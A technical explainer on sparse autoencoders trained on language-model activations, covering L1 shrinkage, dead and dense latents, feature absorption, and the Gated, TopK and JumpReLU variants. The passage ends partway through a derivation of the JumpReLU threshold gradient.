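# Sparsity penalties, dead latents and dense latents in sparse autoencoders trained on language models

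## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how is its quality measured?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Today SAEs are used mainly on language models. The individual numbers inside these models have no obvious meaning, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, use SAEs to break the models' internal activity into parts a person can recognise, such as a direction that is active on text in Arabic script.

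That example comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which applied the method to a one-layer model. A year later OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries on GPT-4. Researchers still disagree about how useful SAEs are. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review evaluations in which SAEs lost to simple baselines at detecting known concepts and at steering a model towards them, but argue that SAEs are strong tools for finding concepts that nobody specified beforehand. The penalty that keeps the sum short strongly affects which directions the dictionary contains, and both uses depend on those directions.

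### The residual stream and superposition

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token from its first layer to its last. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. Anyone looking for meaning in the stream has to look for directions rather than individual coordinates, because rotating the whole space and the model's weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

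The residual stream has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that read from it and write to it. A single MLP layer, the feed-forward half of a transformer block, typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the neurons in the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

A space of $d$ dimensions holds at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, but far more that are nearly orthogonal. The cosine similarity of two random directions shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, which *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses to build artificial test data. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model often used in this literature, $d$ is 2,304 and $1/\sqrt{d}$ is about 0.02. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) placed 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions and found that the largest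 cosine similarity between any two was 0.09.

Superposition is the hypothesis that language models store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly orthogonal. A feature here is a property that the model represents as a direction. When a feature is present, it causes a small false reading on every direction that isn't exactly orthogonal to its own. This interference stays low as long as few features are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) used a tiny network with a narrow middle layer to demonstrate the tradeoff between storing more features and avoiding interference. When features were often present, the network stored only the two most important ones, each in its own orthogonal dimension. When they were present less often, it stored four, arranged in opposite pairs, despite the interference.

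The hypothesis, as He and colleagues break it down, consists of four claims: activations decompose into independent, interpretable features; each feature is a direction, whose magnitude gives the feature's strength; only a few features are active at a time; and there are more features than dimensions. The third claim matters most for what follows, and it may have exceptions. Some information, such as the current token's position in the sentence, is relevant everywhere, so a model may well represent it on every token. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

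### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE takes a residual-stream vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $d$ entries and computes

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Bricken and colleagues introduced this form for MLP activations, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI work on GPT-4, uses it as the baseline on the residual stream. Each of the $n$ entries of $\mathbf{z}$ is the activation of one latent, a hidden unit of the SAE. The number of latents, $n$, is the SAE's width and is usually much larger than $d$. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so every activation is either positive or zero. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of latent $i$, the direction that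 the latent detects in the input. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ when it fires.

The decoder bias $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ represents what all activations have in common, so the latents describe how each activation differs from it. Bricken and colleagues initialize it to the geometric median of the data. The encoder bias $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ holds one number per latent, and a negative value sets a threshold that the match between the input and the latent's encoder vector must exceed before the latent fires. Many papers write the encoder without subtracting $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ from the input. The function is the same, because $-W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ can be folded into the encoder bias after training.

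Training adjusts all of these parameters to minimise, on average over many tokens,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared length of the SAE error, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$. This coefficient sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and a smaller sum. Bricken and colleagues hold every decoder vector at length 1. Without a constraint like this, an SAE could halve its activations and double its decoder vectors, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

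The loss is meant to limit the number of active latents. The L1 sum is a proxy for that number, and penalizing it also makes the SAE systematically underestimate activations, an effect known as shrinkage. Newer designs avoid this proxy. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest activations, and JumpReLU SAEs zero every activation below a learned threshold.

A latent's encoder and decoder vectors can point in different directions. If two latents have similar decoder vectors, their encoder vectors can point further apart, which makes the latents less likely to fire when they shouldn't. Neel Nanda replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model and measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between each latent's encoder and decoder vectors.

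Papers on SAEs use the word "feature" in different ways. Bricken and colleagues use it both for the SAE's units and for what the language model represents, while Peng and colleagues call the unit a feature and its meaning a concept. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, reserve "latent" for the unit and "feature" for the hypothesised property of the language model. The distinction matters here because whether a given latent captures a feature is an empirical question, and it is the main question about latents that fire very often.

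Training an SAE on a large model takes a lot of compute, so much research relies on public collections. Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, contains more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs trained on every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and on a few layers of the 27B model. Llama Scope, from a group centred on Fudan University, contains 256 TopK SAEs, trained at four sites in each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with widths of about 32,000 and 128,000. Google has since released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026), but researchers still use the first collection as a reference set, for example in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026).

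### One forward pass by hand

In this example, the residual stream has two dimensions and the SAE has three latents. The activation is $\mathbf{x} = (4, 1.4)$, the decoder bias is $(1, 1)$, and every encoder bias is $-0.5$. Each latent uses the same vector for encoding and decoding. Subtracting the decoder bias from the activation leaves $(3, 0.4)$.

| Latent | Vector | Dot product with (3, 0.4) | After encoder bias | Activation |
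|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2.12 | −2.62 | 0 |

Only latent 1 fires. The reconstruction is $2.5 \times (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (3.5, 1)$, the SAE error is $(0.5, 0.4)$, and its squared length is $0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty adds 0.25, for a loss of 0.66. The encoder bias causes the 0.5 error along the first axis by lowering latent 1's activation. The 0.4 error along the second axis occurs because the correct latent does not fire.

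### Measuring sparsity and reconstruction

L0 is the number of latents with a nonzero activation, averaged over tokens. The single token above has one such latent. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Sparser SAEs generally reconstruct their inputs less well, so researchers plot L0 against a measure of fidelity and compare whole curves.

The most direct such measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Lieberum and colleagues define it as the squared error of the SAE divided by the squared error of always predicting the mean activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

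$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}.$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the mean. If the mean in the worked example is $(1, 1)$, the token contributes 0.41 to the numerator and 9.16 to the denominator, a ratio of 0.045. He and colleagues report "explained variance" instead, and their formula divides by $\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert_2^2$ without subtracting the mean. For the same reconstruction, it gives 97.7% explained rather than 95.5%. Their formula inflates the score more as the mean gets further from zero, so figures from the two collections are not directly comparable.

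Variance gives every direction equal weight, but a language model may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. Researchers therefore also replace the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs and measure the rise in cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Putting one of the wide Llama Scope SAEs into layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B raised that loss by 0.162. Lieberum and colleagues found larger rises for residual-stream SAEs than for SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, though FVU was roughly the same at all three sites. Their explanation is that everything the earlier layers pass on must go through the residual stream, so even a small error there can harm the model's predictions.

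Some papers convert the rise into a percentage, the loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{original}}},$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy loss with the activation set to zero, with the reconstruction in its place, and with the model untouched. The weakness is in the baseline. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model, which makes the denominator huge and almost any reconstruction look good. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovers 98.2% by this measure, yet GPT-4 with that SAE in place predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

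Good scores on all of these measures would not prove that the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues point to the limiting case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a separate latent for each possible one, but it would reveal no structure.

### Reading a density histogram

The activation density of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. Densities span many orders of magnitude, so researchers plot them in a histogram with a logarithmic horizontal axis.

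Dead latents appear at the far left of the chart or not at all, since zero has no logarithm. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, whereas He and colleagues call it inactive after 100,000. If firings were independent, a latent with a density of one in 100,000 would have about a 37% chance of not firing in the shorter window, so some of the latents He and colleagues call inactive do fire, but rarely. Bricken and colleagues also found many latents that were nearly dead. One of their histograms had a peak around $10^{-7}$, which they named the ultralow density cluster, and another around $10^{-5}$. Almost none of the latents in the ultralow density cluster were interpretable, while almost all of those in the other peak were. Those SAEs read MLP activations in a one-layer model, and the peaks may be elsewhere for SAEs that read the residual stream.

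The ordinary latents form the bulk of the histogram, and the dense latents are at its right edge. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines dense latents as those with a density above 0.1. Lieberum and colleagues computed densities over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens for SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with widths from about 16,000 to 524,000. As width grew, the bulk moved toward lower densities, but a cluster of very frequent latents remained.

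The densities of all latents in the histogram add up to L0. The SAEs in that series have an L0 of about 50, which at the smallest width gives a mean density of 0.3%. One latent that fires on half of all tokens contributes as much to L0 as 164 average ones. This also limits how many dense latents an SAE can have. He and colleagues aim to keep them below 2% of the total, but with an L0 of 50 and a width of 32,768, fewer than 500 latents, or 1.5%, can exceed a density of 0.1 at all. A small share of dense latents can therefore account for much of what is active on any given token.

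Three outcomes of SAE training need explaining. Some latents never fire, so they add nothing to the reconstruction. Others fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, even though the L1 penalty increases with every activation. The latents also don't account for all the variance in the residual stream, and the rest remains in the SAE error.

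## What does an L1 penalty do to the latents an SAE learns?

An L1 penalty pushes an SAE to make its latent activations slightly too small, because smaller activations reduce the penalty. It also pushes the SAE to represent two features with one latent instead of two. Rescaling the latents after training can correct the size of their activations, but it can't separate features that share a latent.

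### Shrinkage in a single latent

Suppose an SAE has one latent with a decoder vector of length 1, and the input, after subtracting the decoder bias, lies along that vector with size $a$. If the latent has activation $z$, the loss is

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z .$$

Its derivative, $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, is zero at $z = a - \lambda/2$. When $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, this value is negative, but a ReLU output can't be, so the best activation is 0. With $\lambda = 1$, inputs of size 5, 1 and 0.4 produce activations of 4.5, 0.5 and 0. Every active latent loses the same amount, $\lambda/2$, so weak activations shrink by a larger fraction. Here the input of 5 shrinks by 10% and the input of 1 by half.

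An L1 penalty makes latents activate less strongly than the best reconstruction requires, because squared error is almost flat near a perfect reconstruction. Lowering an activation from 5 to 4.9 adds only 0.01 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.1. Statisticians call this effect shrinkage and know it from the lasso, a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients.

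When several latents fire together, the same trade-off applies to each. If the activations minimise the loss for a given decoder, the SAE error has a component of exactly $\lambda/2$ along the decoder vector of every active latent. For $k$ active latents with orthogonal decoder vectors, this adds $k\lambda^2/4$ to the squared error, or 12.5 for 50 latents at $\lambda = 1$. A real encoder only approximates this optimum, because it computes each activation with one linear map and a ReLU. Even so, part of the variance an L1 SAE leaves unexplained lies along directions it has already learned.

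### The scaling loophole

This derivation assumes that decoder vectors have a fixed length of 1, as Bricken and colleagues require. Without that constraint, training could keep shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate, until the penalty was negligible and no longer encouraged sparsity.

The April 2024 training recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) closes this loophole in another way. It leaves the lengths free and changes the penalty to

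$$\lambda \sum_i z_i \,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2 ,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$. Dividing $z_i$ by 10 and multiplying $\mathbf{d}_i$ by 10 now has no effect on the penalty. The product $z_i \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2$ is the length of the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction, which is also what the original penalty measures when decoder vectors have length 1. Anthropic considers this the most important change to its method since *Towards Monosemanticity*, though the team did not test every change separately.

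Shrinkage remains under both repairs, and Anthropic lists it among the things still to improve. The recipe scales activations to an average length of $\sqrt{d}$ and suggests $\lambda = 5$ as a default. For a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma 2 2B, the average length would be 48, and the penalty would lower the activation of a latent firing alone by 2.5. In Anthropic's SAEs on the residual stream of a four-layer model, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut L0 from 82 to 9 and increased the normalised squared error from 0.095 to 0.255. The error rose both because active latents shrank and because other latents stopped firing.

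### How much do real SAEs shrink activations?

In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) trained L1 SAEs with 2,048 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-70m, a small open model with six layers and 512 dimensions. On average, reconstructions were between 0.84 and 0.89 times as long as their inputs in each of the first five layers, and 0.995 times as long in the last.

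These ratios overstate shrinkage. As Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out, an imperfect reconstruction is shorter than its input even when it has no systematic bias. If the squared error is 10% of the input's squared length, an unbiased SAE has a ratio of about 0.95. They propose a measure that allows for this:

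$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{\mathbf{x}} \cdot \mathbf{x}]} .$$

$\gamma$ is the single number that minimizes squared error when every reconstruction is divided by it. It is 1 when there is no bias and below 1 when there is shrinkage. For L1 SAEs, $\gamma$ was below 1 both on the MLP activations of a one-layer model and in Pythia-2.8B, and the bias grew as $\lambda$ increased. For Gated SAEs, which apply the L1 penalty only to the choice of active latents and estimate their sizes separately, $\gamma$ was close to 1.

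Wright and Sharkey tried to repair their SAEs after training. They gave each latent a scaling factor, froze the encoder so that the same latents would fire on the same tokens, and continued training without the penalty. The scaling factors reduced the squared error by 6% on average. They also closed 16% of the perplexity gap between the original model and the model running on reconstructions, where perplexity is a measure of prediction quality derived from cross-entropy. Retraining the decoder vectors as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%.

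Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a similar test on the one-layer model. They froze the directions of an L1 SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement achieved by Gated SAEs, so they attribute the rest to better encoder and decoder directions. They also discarded the encoders and used a search algorithm to find a good sparse combination of decoder vectors for each input. When the algorithm could use 30 latents, the best L1 dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of about 100, which was trained with a weaker penalty than the SAEs with an L0 closer to 30. They suggest this may be because L1 SAEs tend to have many barely active latents, which makes their L0 a noisy measure. But the result also fits the idea that a strong L1 penalty distorts the dictionary itself.

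Wright and Sharkey expected the correction factors to depend only on how strongly a latent activates, because the formula $a - \lambda/2$ does not include how often it fires. But in the layer they analysed, a latent's log frequency also correlated with its correction factor (0.65 after controlling for activation strength). The penalty had suppressed frequent but weak latents the most.

Their derivation omits the decoder bias, which may account for part of the discrepancy. The penalty does not apply to the bias, so training can shift some of a frequent latent's contribution onto it. If a latent fires with size $a$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and the bias adjusts freely, minimising the loss over both gives

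$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2(1 - p)} .$$

For a latent that fires on 2% of tokens, the deduction is only 2% larger than before, which is too little to explain a correlation across ordinary latents. For one that fires on 50% of tokens, the deduction is twice as large as before. A dense latent therefore needs stronger activations than a rare one to stay active under the same L1 penalty.

### Why merging lowers the penalty

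If two features with orthogonal directions fire together, each at size 1, and each has its own latent, the activations add up to 2. A single latent that points halfway between them needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, to produce the same vector, so the penalty falls by 29% with no loss of accuracy. Merging $k$ such features into one latent reduces the sum from $k$ to $\sqrt{k}$.

If the two features always occur together, a merged latent is a reasonable description of the data, and no SAE could distinguish them. Merging becomes a problem when the features also occur separately, because an SAE with spare latents can then keep one for each feature and add another for the combination.

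*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE can describe every coloured shape using six latents with two active at a time, or using nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The larger dictionary lowers the penalty even if colour and shape are statistically independent, but its "blue square" latent doesn't show that the model represents blue and square separately. The extreme case is the infinitely wide SAE that Gao and colleagues warn about, which has a latent for every possible activation.

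### Feature absorption

Merging can also happen without any spare latents if one feature implies another. For example, the token "short" always starts with S. A researcher would hope for one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short", both active on that token. The SAE can lower its penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to the decoder vector of the "short" latent and keeping the general latent inactive on "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

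They prove that absorption lowers the L1 loss in a simple case. Let $\mathbf{f}_1$ be the direction of the general feature and $\mathbf{f}_2$ the direction of the specific one, orthogonal and of length 1. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The general latent has encoder vector $\mathbf{f}_1 - \delta \mathbf{f}_2$, so its activation is 1 on most S words but only $1 - \delta$ on "short". The specific latent has decoder vector $\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta \mathbf{f}_1$, which supplies the missing $\delta \mathbf{f}_1$. The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$, but the sum of activations on "short" falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1.

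The proof understates the penalty on the absorbing latent, because that latent's decoder vector is longer than 1. With either fix for the scaling loophole, the penalty on "short" is proportional to $(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$. This still keeps falling as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so the conclusion holds, but the reduction is smaller than in the proof.

| Degree of absorption | Sum of activations on "short", with unit decoder vectors | Active latents on "short" |
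|---|---|---|
| None (δ = 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Half (δ = 0.5) | 1.62 | 2 |
| Full (δ = 1) | 1.41 | 1 |

A lower loss does not guarantee that training will find this solution, so Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data. The data had four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions, one firing on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each, and the SAE had four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one of the rare features fired only alongside the common one, the rare feature's latent absorbed the common feature's direction, and the common feature's latent did not fire whenever the rare feature was present. This lowers the common latent's density from 25% to 20%, so absorption makes general latents look more specialised than the features they track.

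Absorption is often partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the common feature, the absorbing latent could not always supply the right amount of it, so the general latent fired weakly to make up the difference. The general latent fired at 0.22 when both features had size 1, and did not fire when the common feature dropped to 0.75. A weaker form of absorption also occurred when the rare feature appeared without the common one in 5% of cases. According to *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, whether absorption survives such exceptions depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty.

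### Absorption in language models

To look for absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word as the general feature, because they could check its correct value for every token. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that list words with their first letters and end with a word whose letter is missing. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to labelled examples, on the residual stream at that last word. The direction of the S probe, for example, served as the reference for "starts with S". The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

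One SAE at layer 3 had a latent that looked like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81. It fired on most S words in the test, but on "short" a latent for variants of that word fired instead. The second latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction.

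Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the language model used this contribution. They set individual latents to zero and measured the effect on how much the model favoured the correct letter over the others. On "short", removing the absorbing latent had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe direction from that latent's decoder vector before repeating the test. The model was getting the first letter from a latent that a researcher would have labelled "short", while the latent labelled "starts with S" did not activate.

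To find out how common this is, they looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents for the letter fired. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent had a much larger effect than the rest and pointed at least slightly along the probe direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. The count is probably too low, because it excludes partial absorption and cases where several latents share the general direction.

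First letters are an unusually favourable case for absorption, though, because a word's spelling determines its first letter and SAEs learn many latents that track a single word. Most of the general features that researchers care about, such as deception or bias, don't have more specific features that always imply them. The experiment shows that a latent can have unexpected gaps, but we can't infer from the rate for first letters how large the gaps are in other latents.

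Later papers measure absorption differently and test for it in more kinds of features. The original method, which relies on ablation, does not work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model gives its answer. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, drops the ablation and compares how much the main latents and the other latents contribute along the probe direction. This works at any layer, but it no longer checks that the model uses the absorbed direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a fractional score that can detect partial absorption, and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts. *Tree SAE* (2026) also uses the first-letter task to evaluate an SAE designed for hierarchical features. Researchers now treat absorption as a standard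 weakness that new designs should overcome.

### Are the latents in wide SAEs combinations?

Leask and colleagues looked for merged latents by comparing SAEs of different widths on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction because they captured information the smaller SAE had missed, while others made it worse because they duplicated latents it already had. When they replaced those existing latents with the larger SAE's versions, L0 fell on average. The larger SAE was therefore using part of its extra width to describe the same information with fewer active latents.

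Some of this is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace a broad latent in a small one. But Leask and colleagues also found latents in the larger SAE that each closely resembled several latents in the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

To decompose such latents, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the first. It had 2,304 latents and reconstructed each of the 49,152 decoder vectors from about four of them. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The Android latent broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

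Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right 73% of the time on a sample of 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents that a narrower SAE, similar in width to the meta-SAE, learns directly from the model's activations. Replacing the meta-latents with their closest counterparts from such an SAE and retraining the meta-SAE's encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

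The results do not establish that the sparsity penalty created all of these combinations. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and the rest may contain something specific to Einstein that no list of general properties captures. A language model could also have a genuine Einstein feature whose direction overlaps with "science" and "German" because the same later computations use all three. Its decoder vector would decompose in the same way, so the meta-SAE shows that many latents can be divided but not whether the language model uses each one as a single feature.

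### Which effects are peculiar to L1?

The shrinkage derived above occurs because the L1 penalty increases with the size of an activation. A penalty on the number of active latents doesn't cause this shrinkage, because it doesn't depend on how large the nonzero activations are. It also avoids the scaling loophole, because making an activation ten times smaller doesn't change how many latents are active.

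Other ways of enforcing sparsity can also encourage merging and absorption. In the example of two features firing together, sharing a latent reduces L1 by 29% but halves the number of active latents, which is what an L0 penalty counts. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but it can use only $k$ latents on each token. If it covers "short" and "starts with S" with one latent, it can use the other for something else and reduce its error. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in Gemma Scope SAEs, which are JumpReLU models trained with an L0 penalty. They also found it in L1 SAEs that they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK SAEs that they trained on the Llama model, but they trained too few of these to show which type absorbs most.

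Every small increase in $\delta$ lowers the L1 penalty, so gradient descent on that penalty pushes towards absorption from the start. In this simplified case, partial absorption doesn't lower an L0 penalty, because the number of active latents stays at 2 until absorption is complete, when it drops to 1.

SAEs would still merge some features without a sparsity penalty. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features mixes correlated features, and trace this to the reconstruction loss. Suppose a rare feature has a latent, and a second feature, which has none, is present half the time the first is and never otherwise. If both features have size 1, a latent that adds only the first feature's direction leaves an average squared error of 0.5 when it fires. Adding half of the second direction as well reduces this to 0.25,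 although the reconstruction is then wrong every time. A wider SAE could give the second feature its own latent, but Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs.

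## What changes when the penalty counts active latents instead of summing their activations?

SAEs that directly limit the number of active latents avoid shrinkage and reconstruct activations more accurately at the same L0. A count has no useful gradient, so researchers have had to find ways to work around this. Several of these designs also produce more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens.

### One latent under an L0 penalty

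Take the single latent from the L1 calculation again, with a decoder vector of length 1 and an input of size $a$ along it. Under an L0 penalty, the loss is

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda \,\mathbf{1}[z > 0],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the latent fires and 0 if it doesn't. If the latent fires, the best activation is $z = a$, which leaves a loss of $\lambda$. If it stays silent, the loss is $a^2$. The latent should therefore fire when $a^2$ exceeds $\lambda$, and it should fire at full size.

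With $\lambda = 0.25$, the latent fires only on inputs above 0.5, the same cut-off as for the L1 penalty with $\lambda = 1$. Inputs of 5, 1 and 0.4 produce activations of 5, 1 and 0 without shrinkage, whereas under L1 they produced 4.5, 0.5 and 0.

Gradient descent can't directly minimise a loss that counts active latents, because it relies on how the loss responds to small changes. Lowering a latent's activation from 5 to 4.9 leaves the count unchanged, and the count drops by 1 only when the activation reaches zero. Early SAEs used the L1 sum of activations as a proxy because it falls with every small reduction.

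### Gated SAEs separate the two decisions

In a ReLU encoder, a latent's pre-activation determines both whether it fires and how strongly. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low but sometimes positive when the feature is absent. With a ReLU, the latent fires whenever this value is positive, even if the feature is absent. Lowering the encoder bias removes these false activations, but it reduces the correct ones by the amount the bias was lowered.

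Gated SAEs, an earlier design from the same group at Google DeepMind, compute a gate value $g_i$ and a magnitude $m_i$ for each latent:

$$g_i = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + b^{\text{gate}}_i, \qquad m_i = e^{r_i}\,\mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + b^{\text{mag}}_i .$$

The activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(m_i)$ if $g_i$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Both formulas use the same encoder vector $\mathbf{w}_i$, so the design adds only two parameters per latent.

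The gate is a step function, so counting open gates would again give no gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead apply the L1 penalty to the positive gate values and require those values to give a good reconstruction of their own:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{z}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{g}) \rVert_1 + \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{g})) \rVert_2^2 .$$

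The last term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it trains the gates without changing the decoder. Letting this term update the decoder as well made the SAEs' reconstructions worse. This suggests that an L1 penalty harms reconstruction partly through its effect on the decoder vectors.

In the one-latent example with $\lambda = 1$, a Gated SAE still shrinks the gate value for an input of 5 to 4.5, but the reconstruction uses the magnitude, which can be 5. The gate opens for inputs above 0.5. Because the L1 penalty still controls which latents fire, Gated SAEs are useful for testing what causes dense latents.

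### A fixed budget of active latents

A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each token, so training just minimises the squared error, usually with an extra term to prevent dead latents. The researcher sets L0 directly through $k$, instead of training several SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ to find one with the right L0.

TopK gives every token the same budget of $k$ active latents, however much information the token's activation carries. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the budget to a whole batch of $n$ tokens, so the SAE keeps the $nk$ largest latent activations wherever they occur in the batch. In one of the paper's SAEs, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the marker that opens each text, whose activation carries little information.

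A token's activations shouldn't depend on which other tokens are in its batch, so BatchTopK SAEs switch to a fixed threshold after training. Bussmann and colleagues record the smallest activation kept in each of several batches, average these values, and set every activation below the average to zero.

*Priors in Time* (2025) treats a budget of active latents as a penalty whose coefficient adjusts until the SAE meets the budget. TopK has a separate coefficient for each token, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. In the one-latent calculation, a cut-off of $\theta$ corresponds to an L0 penalty with $\lambda = \theta^2$. On a token with many strong features, the TopK cut-off is high, so a moderately strong feature may be inactive even though it would be active on a token with fewer strong features.

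### JumpReLU SAEs and the missing gradient

A JumpReLU SAE has a learned threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent. Let $\pi_i$ be the encoder's output for latent $i$ before thresholding. The activation is $\pi_i$ if $\pi_i$ exceeds $\theta_i$, and 0 otherwise. A Gated SAE with shared encoder vectors computes a function of the same form, so the two differ mainly in how they are trained. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train JumpReLU SAEs to minimize squared error plus $\lambda$ times the number of active latents.

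Suppose a threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.41. For a token with $\pi_i = 3$, nothing changes, and the same is true of almost every other token. The loss on any single token is therefore flat in $\theta_i$, except for a jump. But a few tokens have values between 0.40 and 0.41, so the loss averaged over all possible tokens changes smoothly. For the single latent above, the derivative of this average is

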